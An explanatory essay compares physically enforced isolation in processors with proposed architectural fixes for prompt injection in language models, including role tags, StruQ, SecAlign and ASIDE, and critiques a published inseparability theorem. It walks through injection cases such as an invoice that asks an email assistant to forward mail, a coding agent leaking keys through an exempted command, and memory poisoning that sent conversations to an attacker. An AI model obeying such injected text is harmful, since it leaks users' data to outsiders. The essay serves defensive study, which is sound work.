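# How physically enforced isolation fails and what that means for architectural fixes to prompt injection

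## Code, data and privilege in processors and in language models

Computer security depends on keeping the parts of a system apart. A web page should not be able to rewrite the browser that displays it, and a game should not be able to read the password manager running beside it. A *boundary* is a rule that one part of a system may not read, change or command another, and its *enforcer* is the component that makes the rule hold. In ordinary computers, a circuit in the processor enforces the most basic boundaries by checking each memory access and blocking those that break the rules.

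Large language models, the text-predicting systems behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, contain no such circuit. They take in their owner's instructions and a stranger's email as one run of text, and the stranger's words can steer them. Security researchers call this *prompt injection*. Some of them now propose architectural fixes, which would build something that does the missing circuit's job into the model or the software around it. One reason to examine these proposals closely is that researchers have repeatedly bypassed the circuits in processors by reusing code that the machine already trusted, causing errors in memory chips and measuring the traces that secret data leaves behind.

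### One memory for programs and numbers

A processor has a small register, called the program counter, that holds a memory address. The processor reads the bits at that address, decodes them as an instruction (add two numbers, copy a value, jump elsewhere), carries it out, updates the program counter and repeats. Nothing in the bits marks them as instructions. The same pattern could also represent a price or part of a name, and the processor treats it as an instruction only because the program counter holds its address.

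This goes back to a design choice of the 1940s. The von Neumann architecture, which John von Neumann described in 1945, stores programs and data in the same memory. Speed was one reason, according to *Reckoners*, a history of early computing, because an electronic machine needs its instructions as fast as it needs its numbers. In *Preliminary discussion of the logical design of an electronic computing instrument*, Burks, Goldstine and von Neumann (1946) wrote that one memory could hold both "if the machine can in some fashion distinguish a number from an order".

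For a long time, most machines met that condition by convention. Programmers wrote code so that the program counter never pointed to data, but an attacker has no reason to follow that convention. *Bridging the Band Gap* (2021), a primer for physicists, lists the ability to read data and then execute it as code as an advantage of the von Neumann design. Loading any program from a disk depends on this ability, but it also makes buffer overflow attacks possible. If a program sets aside a fixed space for input and fails to check the length, a longer input spills into neighbouring memory, and the processor can end up running what the attacker typed. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, date the early warnings to 1972 and count about three decades before the defences matured.

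The Harvard architecture prevents data from being executed as instructions by keeping the two in separate memories, each with its own addresses and wiring. The Harvard Mark I, which gave the architecture its name, read instructions from punched tape and kept numbers in electromechanical counters, so no number could become an instruction. This separation makes a Harvard machine less flexible, because it needs extra steps to run anything that arrives as data, including every downloaded program. General-purpose computers therefore use a compromise. *Bridging the Band Gap* explains that most modern processors have separate caches (small, fast memories close to the processing core) for instructions and data, with a single address space behind them. This split improves speed but does little for security. Even fully separate memories have proved vulnerable to other kinds of attack.

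### Permissions and privilege levels

General-purpose machines protect memory with the *page table*. The operating system divides memory into small blocks called pages and keeps a table recording which physical memory each program may use, and whether it may read, write to or execute that memory. The processor applies these entries at every memory access.

One permission in the table, the *no-execute bit*, directly addresses the von Neumann problem by stopping the processor from running a page's contents as code. The Burroughs 5000 of 1961 did something similar with tags on memory, but the idea reached ordinary PCs only when AMD introduced the bit in 2003. Operating systems then adopted a policy that a page may be writable or executable, but never both. An attacker's oversized input is necessarily in a writable page, so when the program counter gets there, the processor halts the program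 and transfers control to the operating system.

The check is strong because it is so simple. The circuit reads one bit when it fetches an instruction. It does not examine the bytes or estimate whether they look malicious, so the result is the same whatever the attacker wrote. For the same reason, it does not stop code that already has permission to run.

The no-execute bit is useful only if an attacker can't change it, so processors have *privilege levels*. The kernel, the core of the operating system, runs at a level that can edit the page tables that hold this bit. Ordinary programs run in user mode, where any attempt to edit them fails. A program that needs a privileged operation must request it through fixed entry points, where the kernel's code takes over and determines whether to allow it. The no-execute boundary therefore depends on the boundary between user and kernel. Both depend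 on the memory chips, because a page table is itself data in ordinary memory, where someone could corrupt it.

Different boundaries protect different things. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, sorted violations into unauthorized release of information, unauthorized modification and unauthorized denial of use. Confidentiality means no unauthorized reading, and integrity means no unauthorized changes. A system can lose one and keep the other, as when a clerk copies the payroll file without permission but doesn't change it.

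Attacks on hardware differ in a similar way. A *fault attack* makes hardware compute or store a wrong value, for example by flipping a bit in a memory chip. This first damages integrity, but a wrong value in a page table can then expose secrets too. A *side channel* is a physical or timing effect, such as how long an operation takes, that reveals protected information no rule allows anyone to read. It changes nothing that the victim would notice.

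### Tokens, embeddings and attention

Although a conversation with a language model looks like an exchange of messages, *Agentic AI and Security* describes it as a single growing document, to which the model only adds the next piece.

Software first cuts the text into *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed list. The lists that Pant and colleagues examined, from three models, have 32,000 to 152,000 entries. Each token then becomes an *embedding*, which is a vector, or long row of numbers. The same token always gets the same vector, so the word "send" enters the model identically whether the developer or a stranger wrote it. The model also receives each token's position in the text, but the position doesn't identify who wrote it.

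The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, where *attention* mixes them. At each position the model computes a weighted sum over the positions it can see. Pant and colleagues write the step so as to show where trusted and untrusted text meet:

$$\tilde h_c \;=\; \sum_{j\in T}\alpha_{cj}\,W_V h_j \;+\; \sum_{j\in U}\alpha_{cj}\,W_V h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the vector at position $j$, $W_V$ is a matrix fixed in training, and $\alpha_{cj}$ is the weight that position $c$ gives to position $j$. $T$ is the set of positions holding trusted text and $U$ the set holding untrusted text. The split into two sums is only for analysis, since the model passes on only their total. Setting all the weights on $U$ to zero would keep the untrusted text out, but the model could then no longer read the document it was supposed to summarise.

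After its last layer, the model produces a probability for every possible next token. Software picks one token, appends it to the document and runs the model again. If the output is formatted as a tool request, such as one to send an email, the software carries it out.

Developers try to mark the source of each part of a language model's input. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the usual scheme, in which software wraps each stretch of text in *role tags*: system text comes from the developer, user text from the person using the model, and tool text from web pages, files and emails. Each tag is a *trust label*, a mark set by the surrounding software to show whether a piece of input is trusted instruction or untrusted data. The tags go with an *instruction hierarchy*, in which system text outranks user text, and the model may use tool text as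 information but must never follow instructions in it. As designed, this looks much like a processor's privilege levels.

A processor's hardware enforces privilege, using a level stored in a register that user programs cannot write to. In a language model, a role tag is made of tokens in the same stream as the text it labels, and its effect depends on how much weight the model learned in training to give it. Pant and colleagues fed system prompts and ordinary chat messages to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024, and measured the statistical distance between its internal representations of the two groups. The distance rose from 0.61 at the first layer to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 near the output. They conclude that the model partly separates instructions from data and then fails to keep them apart. However, system prompts and chat messages also differ in subject and tone, so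 the distance may have little to do with who wrote the text.

To avoid that confound, Ye and colleagues trained small classifiers on the model's internal state using identical text in different tags, so that only the tags could make a difference. They then applied the classifiers to text whose style and tag disagreed. Style outweighed the tag, so text that sounds like a user registers inside the model as user text even when its tag marks it as a web page. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack succeeded 2% of the time where this confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. In *Interesting Paper Exploring Prompt Injection*, Schneier (2026) highlighted their conclusion that role tags were "a formatting trick that became the security architecture".

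### Prompt injection

The name dates from September 2022. Riley Goodside had posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI model of the time, had the job of translating a text into French. The text contained an order to output something else, and GPT-3 followed the order. It did so even when the prompt warned that the text might contain tricks of this kind. A day later the programmer Simon Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, proposed the term and pointed at the cause: developers were building prompts by gluing their own instructions and other people's text into a single string. (According to Wikipedia, Jonathan Cefalu of the company Preamble had reported the flaw to OpenAI that May as "command injection".)

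Willison at first hoped for an interface with two inputs, one for the instruction and one for the data. A reader pointed out that an OpenAI model with those two fields already existed, and that text in the data field could still take it over. The interface separated the two fields, but the model processed them as one stream, so nothing enforced the boundary. By April 2023 Willison had added a note that the two-input idea looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on current architectures.

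The attacker does not have to be the person typing. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI, NIST (2025), the US standards institute, calls prompt injection *direct* when the system's main user supplies the hostile instructions, and *indirect* when the attacker controls a resource that the model will read later, such as a document or a web page. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for* and demonstrated it against Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. They argued that a model that retrieves outside text is similar to a computer running arbitrary code. Email stood out among their routes of attack because the attacker can send the text instead of waiting for someone to look it up.

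An email assistant illustrates the risk. The owner of a small firm asks it each month to find the invoices in the inbox, add them up and send the total to the accountant. The developer's description of the assistant's duties is system text, the owner's request is user text, and the invoices arrive as tool text. Anyone who knows the firm's email address can send one. The assistant can search the mailbox, read attachments and send mail.

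Suppose an invoice contains a sentence asking the assistant to send other correspondence to an outside address. If the assistant complies, the firm has lost confidentiality through an indirect prompt injection. Now suppose the invoice contains a false amount but no instruction. The assistant does what its owner asked, and the accountant gets a wrong total. This is a *data-only attack*, and it compromises the integrity of the firm's data. Perfect separation of instructions from data would stop the first attack but not the second.

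### How far the likeness goes

The best-known statement of the comparison, security technologist Bruce Schneier's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024), starts with telephones. In the 1960s, callers could get free calls by playing a 2,600 Hz tone into an AT&T pay phone, and a toy whistle from a cereal box could produce the tone. AT&T changed its tones, made them more complicated and tried to keep them secret, but the problem remained because commands to the switch travelled along the same path as voices. Signaling System 7, a standard from the 1980s, fixed this by moving the commands to a separate channel, where callers' tones could not reach them. Schneier treats buffer overflows and prompt injection as the same kind of vulnerability. Austria's computer emergency team, CERT.at (2025), draws the same parallel with the phone network.

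Schneier expects that an AI researcher will one day separate the two paths in AI as well, but says this cannot be done with today's language models. The phone company could separate the channels because no caller needed to control the switch by voice, whereas people want a language model's input to change what it does. Schneier's argument does not distinguish training data, which changes the model itself, from prompts, which change only what it computes on that occasion, but the argument still holds for prompts alone.

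*Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that reads a software ticket, finds that it depends on another ticket and decides to read both. The agent has changed its plan because of outside text, and its user wants it to. The paper compares this to programs that load extra code while running, as browsers do with every page. Browsers manage the risk because they know where each script came from and run it in a confined space. Current agents mostly have neither safeguard. The invoice assistant faces the same difficulty whenever a supplier writes that one bill replaces another, because that sentence is data but should still change what the assistant does.

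In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre warns against the comparison with SQL injection, which had seemed the most natural one to Willison. SQL is the language programs use to query databases. In SQL injection, an attacker types part of a command into, say, a name field, and the database runs it. Parameterised queries prevent this completely because the program sends the command and the values separately, and the database engine never interprets a value as a command. A developer who thinks of prompt injection in these terms will expect a similar cure. David C doubts that one exists, because a model doesn't distinguish between instructions and data and only predicts the next token. Training a model to prefer instructions, or highlighting the data for it, tries to add this distinction to a technology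 that doesn't have it built in.

David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". In security, a confused deputy is a privileged program that an outsider tricks into using its privileges on the outsider's behalf. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C thinks the model can't be, and that designers should therefore limit what it can do and avoid uses that cannot tolerate the remaining risk.

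Nine months earlier, NIST had called the missing separation of channels a flaw similar to the one behind SQL injection. The two agencies do not really contradict each other, since NIST was describing the cause and David C the chances of fixing it. *ASIDE* (2025), which proposes an architectural fix, gives some support to David C's view. It reports earlier experiments in which no tested model reliably separated instructions from data, and better prompts and further training did not solve the problem.

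Bits in a von Neumann memory have no inherent type either, but engineers added one from outside with a permission bit, so the absence of an inherent distinction cannot be the whole argument. The permission bit worked because a processor has a definite moment, the fetch, at which data would become code, and a circuit can check the bit then. Such a moment is hard to find inside a language model. Pant and colleagues match the program counter with attention in a table of correspondences, which they call explanatory and not part of their proof. That row looks like the weakest, because a program counter points at one place at a time, while attention draws on the whole stream at once, in proportions that shift with every token. A clear moment does come later, when the model outputs a tool call and ordinary software has to decide whether to run it.

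Christodorescu and colleagues ask the reader to imagine memory protection built on a no-execute bit that worked only with some probability. A check that stops 99% of forbidden accesses leaves an attacker free to search for the other 1%. Pant and colleagues go further and offer a proof that no defence inside the shared stream can be perfect. They argue that training covers a finite number of phrasings, while the number of possible phrasings is infinite. This establishes that training gives no guarantee, but they also conclude that the defence must fail on some untested phrasing, which does not follow because a model may correctly handle a phrasing that nobody tried. In their own small trial, two open models refused all five injected requests. The property they prove unattainable is also an odd proxy for safety. It requires that a model's decisions not depend on how untrusted text is worded,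 so a model that obeyed every instruction in untrusted text, however worded, would satisfy it. *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, a later essay on Schneier's site, seems closer to the state of knowledge in conceding that nobody knows whether a model with a single channel can be made immune.

The comparison leads to testable predictions. Defences within the stream, such as filters and training, should keep failing against new wordings, as AT&T's altered tones failed against new whistles. A fix with a real enforcer should hold whatever the wording. Attackers should then look for harm they can do without crossing a forbidden boundary, as they did after the no-execute bit by reusing code that already had permission to run. In the invoice example, no sentence in an invoice could change who receives the email, but a false amount would still get through. The Harvard machines also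 suggest a drawback. If invoices could not influence the assistant's actions at all, it would add up both bills even when a supplier had written that the second replaced the first.

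## Stating what a boundary promises and what enforces it

The claim that a product "separates instructions from data" is too vague to check. A reviewer needs to know which influence the boundary forbids and which component enforces that. For example, the developer of the invoice assistant could promise that no text in an invoice will change who receives the email. A reviewer could then test that promise and look for the component that enforces it. Security engineers have had criteria for judging such a component since 1972.

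### Anderson's reference monitor

The criteria come from *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), written for the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. The panel behind the study worried most about legitimate users who write hostile programs. It proposed a *reference monitor*, which checks a list of what each user may do every time that user's program tries to use another program, a file or a device.

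The system must always invoke the monitor. Any program that can skip it becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. The monitor must be tamper-proof, since an attacker who can alter it can switch it off. It must also be small enough to analyse and test completely, because otherwise nobody can know that it always works.

Anderson applied these requirements to a commercial machine of the time, the HIS 635 running the GCOS III operating system. A hardware register confined each user's program to its own area of memory. But programs needed the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with the register's check suspended, so the machine did not always invoke its monitor. Counting the operating system itself as the monitor would not have met the requirements either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were far too many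 to analyse and testers had already broken into it several times.

The panel had little confidence in such break-in tests because, although they can reveal flaws, a failed attempt leaves the system's security unknown. The panel also assumed that the hardware works properly, and judged that hardware errors had caused few security problems apart from isolated incidents. Fault attacks violate that assumption by deliberately causing hardware errors.

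A language model trained to follow an instruction hierarchy fails at least the size requirement, because nobody can completely analyse billions of learned numbers. Whether it is tamper-proof depends on what counts as tampering. An outsider can't change the model's weights by sending an invoice, but the invoice changes the intermediate values that determine whether the model follows instructions in it. Christodorescu and colleagues add that these values are continuous, so an attacker can use optimisation to search for inputs that look harmless but break the policy.

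*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) puts the monitor outside the model and treats the model the way an operating system treats an unknown program. The system's security then depends on the host operating system, the isolation around the agent, the monitor and the policy it applies. If the system tracks where data came from, its security also depends on the labels that record the origin and the software that carries them.

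Even a perfect monitor enforces only the policy someone gave it. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown places, but its developers had exempted one common network command. An instruction hidden in a code file made the agent leak secret keys with that command. The check worked as written, so the error was in the list of exceptions.

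### Three questions about a trust label

Anderson's requirements concern the mechanism that enforces a boundary. A system built on a language model can also fail earlier, when software decides which text to trust. For any proposal, a reviewer should therefore ask what assigns the trust label, what acts on it, and what happens when the text contradicts it.

| Mechanism | Who writes the trust label? | Who acts on it? | What happens when the content contradicts it? |
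|---|---|---|---|
| Page permission | The kernel, in the page table | A circuit, at every memory access | The processor refuses to run the page, whatever bytes it holds |
| Trained hierarchy | Software that wraps text in role tags | The model, as far as training taught it to | The content can prevail |
| Label inside the model | Software that marks each token in a way the text cannot overwrite | The model, which has to learn what the mark means | The mark stays in place, but the model may still follow the content |
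| Check outside the model | Software that records where text came from, or derives a policy from the user's request | An ordinary program, before a tool call runs | The check still blocks forbidden calls, but the content can influence anything the policy leaves open |

The evidence on the trained hierarchy comes from classifiers that Ye and colleagues built to read a model's internal representation of who is speaking. They took 200 real conversations, wrapped the users' messages in tool tags and ran the classifiers on four models. The classifiers still gave a 76–88% probability that the text came from a user, and never more than a 20% probability that it came from a tool. Labels on system text were also weak. Tokens registered less as system text the further they were from the start of the input, and inserting system tags had no effect.

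A label inside the model can be much harder to forge. In *ASIDE*, the surrounding software decides which tokens count as data, and the model rotates the embeddings of those tokens, so no wording in an email can change the email's label. A simple classifier could then tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. Injections still succeeded, but less often. On one benchmark, their average success rate fell from 45.6% to 28.1%. Because a network can carry perfect information about where a token came from and still act on the wrong text, we have to consider what sets the label separately from what acts on it.

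*CapLite* (2026) is an example of a usable promise enforced by a check outside the model. Its planner sees only the user's request and the tool descriptions, and it fixes the list of actions that change anything before the agent reads any outside text. Injected text can't add such an action, swap its tool or redirect it to a recipient the user did not name. It can still change what the agent looks up, the dates and times it fills in, and its final answer. A threat model needs to list both what injected text can't do and what it still can, and developers tend to leave out the second.

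A system can also lose track of where text came from when it stores the text for later. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app that used the memory feature, which holds a user's preferences. An outside document planted instructions in that memory, and the app then sent the user's later conversations to the attacker's server. The feature treated a stranger's text as the user's own wishes, so any later check that trusted the memory would have relied on a false label. The invoice assistant would have the same weakness if it kept notes about suppliers and later read them as its owner's instructions.

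### Noninterference

The strictest guarantee a boundary can provide is *noninterference*. *Security Policies and Security Models* (Goguen and Meseguer, 1982) defines it for groups of users. One group does not interfere with another if nothing the first group does with certain commands affects what the second group sees. Deleting the first group's uses of those commands from any command history and rerunning the system must leave the second group's output exactly the same.

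In their example, the commands that create, change or delete a file do not interfere with a user called u, so u always reads the same contents. If the file did not exist at the start, u is always told that it doesn't exist, even after someone else has created it. Like Anderson's panel, they set aside faulty hardware.

The definition covers both confidentiality, where a secret must not affect what outsiders see, and integrity, where outsiders' text must not affect a protected decision. In the invoice example, the email must go to the same recipient whichever invoices arrive. An assistant would be useless if its total did not depend on the invoices, so noninterference is the wrong requirement for the total. Later work on programming languages therefore allowed specific flows of information, and *AgentSecBench* (2026) applies this idea to agents by checking a protected property while allowing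 some influence.

Noninterference is hard to establish by testing because it depends on comparing runs. A log showing that the email went to the accountant doesn't show where it would have gone had the invoices been different. Even comparing two runs of a language model settles little, because the model picks its words partly at random and the runs may differ by chance. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) points out that the definition compares whole probability distributions for every context an attacker might supply, so no finite set of observations can establish noninterference by itself. The paper uses noninterference as a standard for judging its own defence and does not claim to meet it.

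Security guarantees can be proved for the ordinary software around a model. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a noninterference theorem for a small programming language in which agents write and run their plans. Even a plan from a fully compromised model has to comply with the policy, as long as the developer has labelled the data sources correctly and placed checks on every sensitive tool. The language also has a command that *endorses* untrusted data, which makes the system treat it as trustworthy from then on. Both attacks that succeeded in the paper's tests used endorsements. A reviewer of such a system should therefore check who is allowed to endorse which data.

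### The inseparability theorem

A model that reads documents for a living cannot satisfy noninterference towards those documents. Pant and colleagues define a weaker property, *Semantic-Faithful Control* (SFC), under which untrusted text may influence the model's decisions through its meaning but not through the way someone encoded it. They apply it to the decisions that carry authority: whether to refuse, whether to call a tool, which policy to apply and whether to write to memory. For trusted instructions $s$ and untrusted texts $u$ and $u'$, SFC requires

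$$u \equiv_{\text{sem}} u' \;\Longrightarrow\; \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s\,\|\,u) \;=\; \Pi_{\text{ctrl}}\,Y(s\,\|\,u').$$

$Y$ is the model's probability distribution over its possible actions, $\Pi_{\text{ctrl}}$ keeps only the decisions that carry authority, and $\equiv_{\text{sem}}$ relates texts that mean the same thing for the task. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) states nearly the same requirement, that an agent's decisions should not vary with "adversarial, task-irrelevant manipulation".

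Whether an assistant satisfies SFC can depend on which texts count as having the same meaning. Pant and colleagues choose a narrow reading, in which two texts are equivalent if they differ only in encoding or in added meaningless strings. An invoice that contains a plain request to forward the owner's mail then differs in meaning from one that doesn't, so an assistant that obeyed the request could still satisfy SFC. On a broader reading, the two invoices are equivalent because they list the same amounts and the task is to add them up, so obeying the request would violate SFC. The theorem is meant to hold on either reading, but a developer who claims to have achieved SFC should say which one applies. A false amount changes the task-relevant meaning on both readings, so SFC does not rule out data-only attacks.

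The proof starts with the problem of telling where a piece of text came from. Suppose someone picks a trusted or an untrusted piece with equal probability and shows an ideal guesser only the vector that represents it inside the model. The guesser's best strategy is to name whichever source produces that vector more often. Its error rate is

$$P_e^{\star} \;=\; \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV, the *total variation distance*, measures how far the two distributions of vectors differ. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that have nothing in common. The overlap between them is $1-\mathrm{TV}$, and the guesser gets half of the overlap wrong. If TV is 0.9, the overlap is 0.1 and the error is 5%. If TV is 0, the guesser might as well toss a coin. Only distributions with no overlap at all allow perfect recovery.

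A model can read an untrusted document only if the document's text gets some weight in the attention sum. An ordinary model chooses its next output from the vector that this sum produces at the latest position, so the untrusted text has some influence on the model's decisions. This does not establish whether an attacker can steer that influence.

The third step, the *finite-coverage lemma*, starts from the fact that training covers only a finite number of the ways to write the same content. Correct behaviour on those versions does not determine the model's behaviour on the rest, because nothing in the architecture forces it to treat equivalent texts alike. In practice, the number of versions is finite because real models accept inputs of limited length, but the lemma requires only that this number grows too fast for training to cover. Pant and colleagues conclude from the three steps that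 no mechanism working solely inside the shared stream can guarantee perfect SFC.

### Limits of the proof

The lemma shows only that training gives no guarantee, which is weaker than showing that an attack exists for every model. A model that refused every request and never called a tool would satisfy SFC perfectly, and the main theorem's three premises do not exclude it. Such a model would be useless, so excluding it requires a premise about usefulness, which the theorem lacks. Pant and colleagues keep to the word "guarantee" in their discussion, but one of their corollaries calls perfect prevention impossible.

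The lemma does establish that passing a finite number of tests doesn't certify a system, which is close to what Anderson's panel concluded about its break-in teams. So a vendor's high benchmark score doesn't prove separation. The lemma doesn't rule out one day certifying a model by analysing its weights, although nobody can do this for a large language model today.

Experiments provide better evidence that attacks exist. Pant and colleagues cite 2023 work by Andy Zou and colleagues, who found apparently meaningless strings that made several models comply with requests they had refused. Those results are direct violations of SFC for the models tested. Pant and colleagues also cite a method that removes much of a model's tendency to refuse by editing its weights. That fits the view that refusal shares its vectors with everything else the model does, but someone who can only send an invoice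 can't edit the weights.

The proof also rests on an assumption that its measurements cannot confirm. Trusted and untrusted text certainly overlap in their raw embeddings, since both use the same words. Pant and colleagues compared collections of system prompts with 50,000 user messages from UltraChat-200K, a dataset of ChatGPT-generated conversations. They found that 62–82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages, depending on the model's token list. Weighted by how often each token occurs, the overlap was 0.52 to 0.55. By the error formula, an ideal guesser who saw one token without its context would be wrong 26–27% of the time.

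However, a model also processes the context and makes its decisions in deeper layers, where the overlap is an assumption. The evidence offered for it is the distance measured inside Llama 3.1 8B, which peaked at 0.91. This distance, called maximum mean discrepancy, can be small for two groups of vectors that lie close together but share no vectors, so it can't show that the groups overlap, only limit how much they do. By a standard inequality, a distance of 0.91 means a TV of at least 0.64 and hence an error of at most about 18%, though the true error could be zero. The measurements also used one averaged vector per text, whereas the theorem concerns the vectors at the positions where the model decides.

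An attacker does not send average text. Pant and colleagues extend their formula to an attacker who chooses untrusted text so that its vectors resemble those of trusted text. They expect the guesser's error to rise towards 50% as the attacker gains computing power, but say they have not proved this. The classifier results of Ye and colleagues are better evidence on this point, because they tested text whose style conflicted with its label and found that the style outweighed the label.

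Even a reliable error rate would not establish whether a system is safe. A model could misjudge who wrote a request and still refuse it because it is harmful. Injections still succeeded against *ASIDE* despite perfect accuracy at its first layer. The error formula describes how much information about the source is available inside the model, but a security property has to concern what the model does with that information.

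Pant and colleagues' only test of behaviour found no breach. They gave two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, the role of a financial assistant with strict rules about what to refuse, and followed an ordinary investment question with each of five known types of attack. Both models refused all five. The replies did change in length, tone and warnings, which Pant and colleagues take as evidence that untrusted text reaches the parts of the model that make decisions. They concede that this does not strictly violate SFC, since the decision to refuse stayed the same. Five attempts on two models are far too few to show that the models are safe.

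Their data do not establish their further claim that Llama resists known attacks while having the same internal geometry as Mistral. They measured internal distances only in Llama, the two models' figures for shared vocabulary differ (66% and 82%), and Mistral resisted the same attacks.

### Architectures the theorem exempts

Pant and colleagues list three kinds of architecture that the theorem does not cover. A system can process trusted and untrusted text in separate encoders that exchange information only through a restricted interface. It can use a hard mask that blocks attention from untrusted text into the computations that control actions. Or it can leave decisions about tools, policies and memory to a program outside the model.

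This proof does not cover exempt systems, so each kind still needs its own security argument. The security of separate encoders depends on what the interface lets through. If the invoice encoder is allowed to pass on free text, that text can contain an instruction. An interface that passes only an amount and a supplier's name from a fixed list would leave much less room for an instruction, although the amount could still be false.

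A model with a hard mask must still be able to read the document. An ordinary model produces its summaries and its tool calls from the same positions, so the designer must first separate the part that decides on actions from the part that writes about the document. A learned gate on attention reduces attention to a source but does not block it completely, as a hard mask does. *Heads of Security* (2026) multiplies a source's attention weight by a number between 0 and 1, which training can push close to 0 but never exactly to 0.

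A program outside the model can refuse a tool call regardless of the model's internal state. But the model usually still proposes the call and fills in at least some of its details, so untrusted text can influence those details within the limits the program allows. In the invoice example, a rule that fixes the accountant as the only recipient would hold whatever the invoice contained, but the invoice could still influence the text of the email.

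Pant and colleagues also count the rotated embeddings of *ASIDE* as an example of the separation their theorem requires, because no text can forge the rotation. This protects the label but doesn't determine how the network acts on it, since the rotated tokens still take part in attention and nothing in the architecture stops the network from following an instruction they contain. The network has to learn to treat rotated tokens as data through *fine-tuning*, a further round of training on examples. Those examples are finite in number, so the finite-coverage lemma applies to *ASIDE* as much as to a model that relies on role tags.

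## Fixes inside the model: role tags, training, rotated embeddings and attention gates

Several research groups have tried to build something like a permission bit into the model itself. Their designs differ in where they apply the trust label. The earliest, from 2024, put it in tags around each message and trained the model to respect them. Later designs add the label to the vector of every token. The newest, *Heads of Security*, applies it where the model computes attention. In all of them, ordinary software decides which text is trusted and passes that decision to the model.

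### Tags in the text

In April 2024, Wallace, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI compared the models of the time to a computer that runs every instruction in kernel mode, so that a stranger's web page has as much authority as the developer. Their paper, *The Instruction Hierarchy*, proposed ranking system text first, user text second and tool text last.

A model that ignored every instruction below the top level would be useless. A car dealer's chatbot, for example, should answer in Spanish if a user asks it to. Wallace and colleagues therefore called a lower-ranked instruction *aligned* if it fits the goals of the higher-ranked instructions, and *misaligned* if it conflicts with those goals or is unrelated to them. The model should follow aligned instructions and ignore misaligned ones, refusing only when it can't otherwise continue.

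The researchers trained the model on examples of both aligned and misaligned instructions. For the aligned ones, they used a language model to split compound requests, such as one for a 20-line poem in Spanish, into parts. They placed the parts at different levels and trained the model to answer as if the whole request had come from the top level. For misaligned instructions, they trained it to answer as if the instruction were absent. They counted every instruction in a web page as misaligned, and generated the injections for these examples with another model, rewarded for confusing its target.

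The team trained GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main models, this way. Its resistance to attacks rose by up to 63%, and by up to 34% on kinds of attack deliberately left out of the training. Describing the hierarchy in the system message, without training, helped much less. The trained model also refused some harmless requests that looked like attacks. Wallace and colleagues expected powerful attacks to still get through.

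Two months earlier, *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) had proposed a simpler scheme with only two levels, prompt and data. The paper also dealt more fully with who can write the tags. If the markers between prompt and data are ordinary text, whoever writes the data can imitate them. StruQ therefore reserves special tokens for the markers, and before the data reaches the model, a filter deletes any text that would turn into one of those tokens. Deleting one string can join the two halves of another, so the filter repeats until none are left.

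Attacks that copied the real markers succeeded 96% of the time against two undefended models, Llama 7B and Mistral 7B, and never against the same models with StruQ. The filter comes fairly close to meeting Anderson's requirements for a reference monitor, because it is small, runs on every input and doesn't depend on the model. But it guarantees only that no outsider can produce the reserved tokens, and the model still has to learn what those tokens mean.

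StruQ teaches this with ordinary training data. It leaves half of the examples unchanged. In the other half, whenever an example has a data part, it inserts an instruction from an unrelated example there, sometimes after a made-up answer and imitation markers. The correct output is still the answer to the prompt. The inserted instructions are harmless and should be ignored only because they appear in the data part, so the model can't succeed by learning to recognise malicious text. It might, however, learn to follow whichever instruction comes first, which would produce the correct outputs in training without any understanding of the markers.

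With this training, hand-written attacks succeeded at most 2% of the time, although a method that searches for effective strings by computer still succeeded in 58% of cases on Llama. Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, traced the weakness to the training objective. StruQ minimises

$$\mathcal L_{\text{StruQ}} \;=\; -\log p(y_w\mid x),$$

where $x$ is an input containing an injection and $y_w$ is the desired response, the one that answers the prompt. Training raises the probability of $y_w$. In a system that sorts pictures into ten categories, this would be enough, because raising the right answer pushes the few wrong ones down. A language model can produce a vast number of responses, so $y_w$ can gain probability while the response to the injection, $y_l$, remains fairly likely.

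SecAlign shows the model both responses and trains it to prefer one to the other. The standard loss for this kind of training, *direct preference optimization* (DPO), is

$$\mathcal L_{\text{DPO}} \;=\; -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{p(y_w\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}\;-\;\beta\log\frac{p(y_l\mid x)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right).$$

Here $p_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this training, $\sigma$ is a function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the difference counts. Both fractions start at 1. The loss falls as the desired response gains probability relative to the undesired one. Companies usually need human raters to judge which of two responses is better, but under this security policy the better response is always the one that answers the trusted prompt.

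In tests by Chen and colleagues, hand-written attacks never succeeded and computer-optimised ones mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time, although the training had used only two simple kinds of injection. Their conclusion that the defence generalises to attacks not yet invented now looks too optimistic, because an attacker that *Heads of Security* trained against a SecAlign model succeeded in 85% of cases. The same paper suggests that the training did not teach the model to rely on the label. When a user gave a SecAlign model a series of separate tasks, it often kept working on an earlier task or treated the new request as data for that task.

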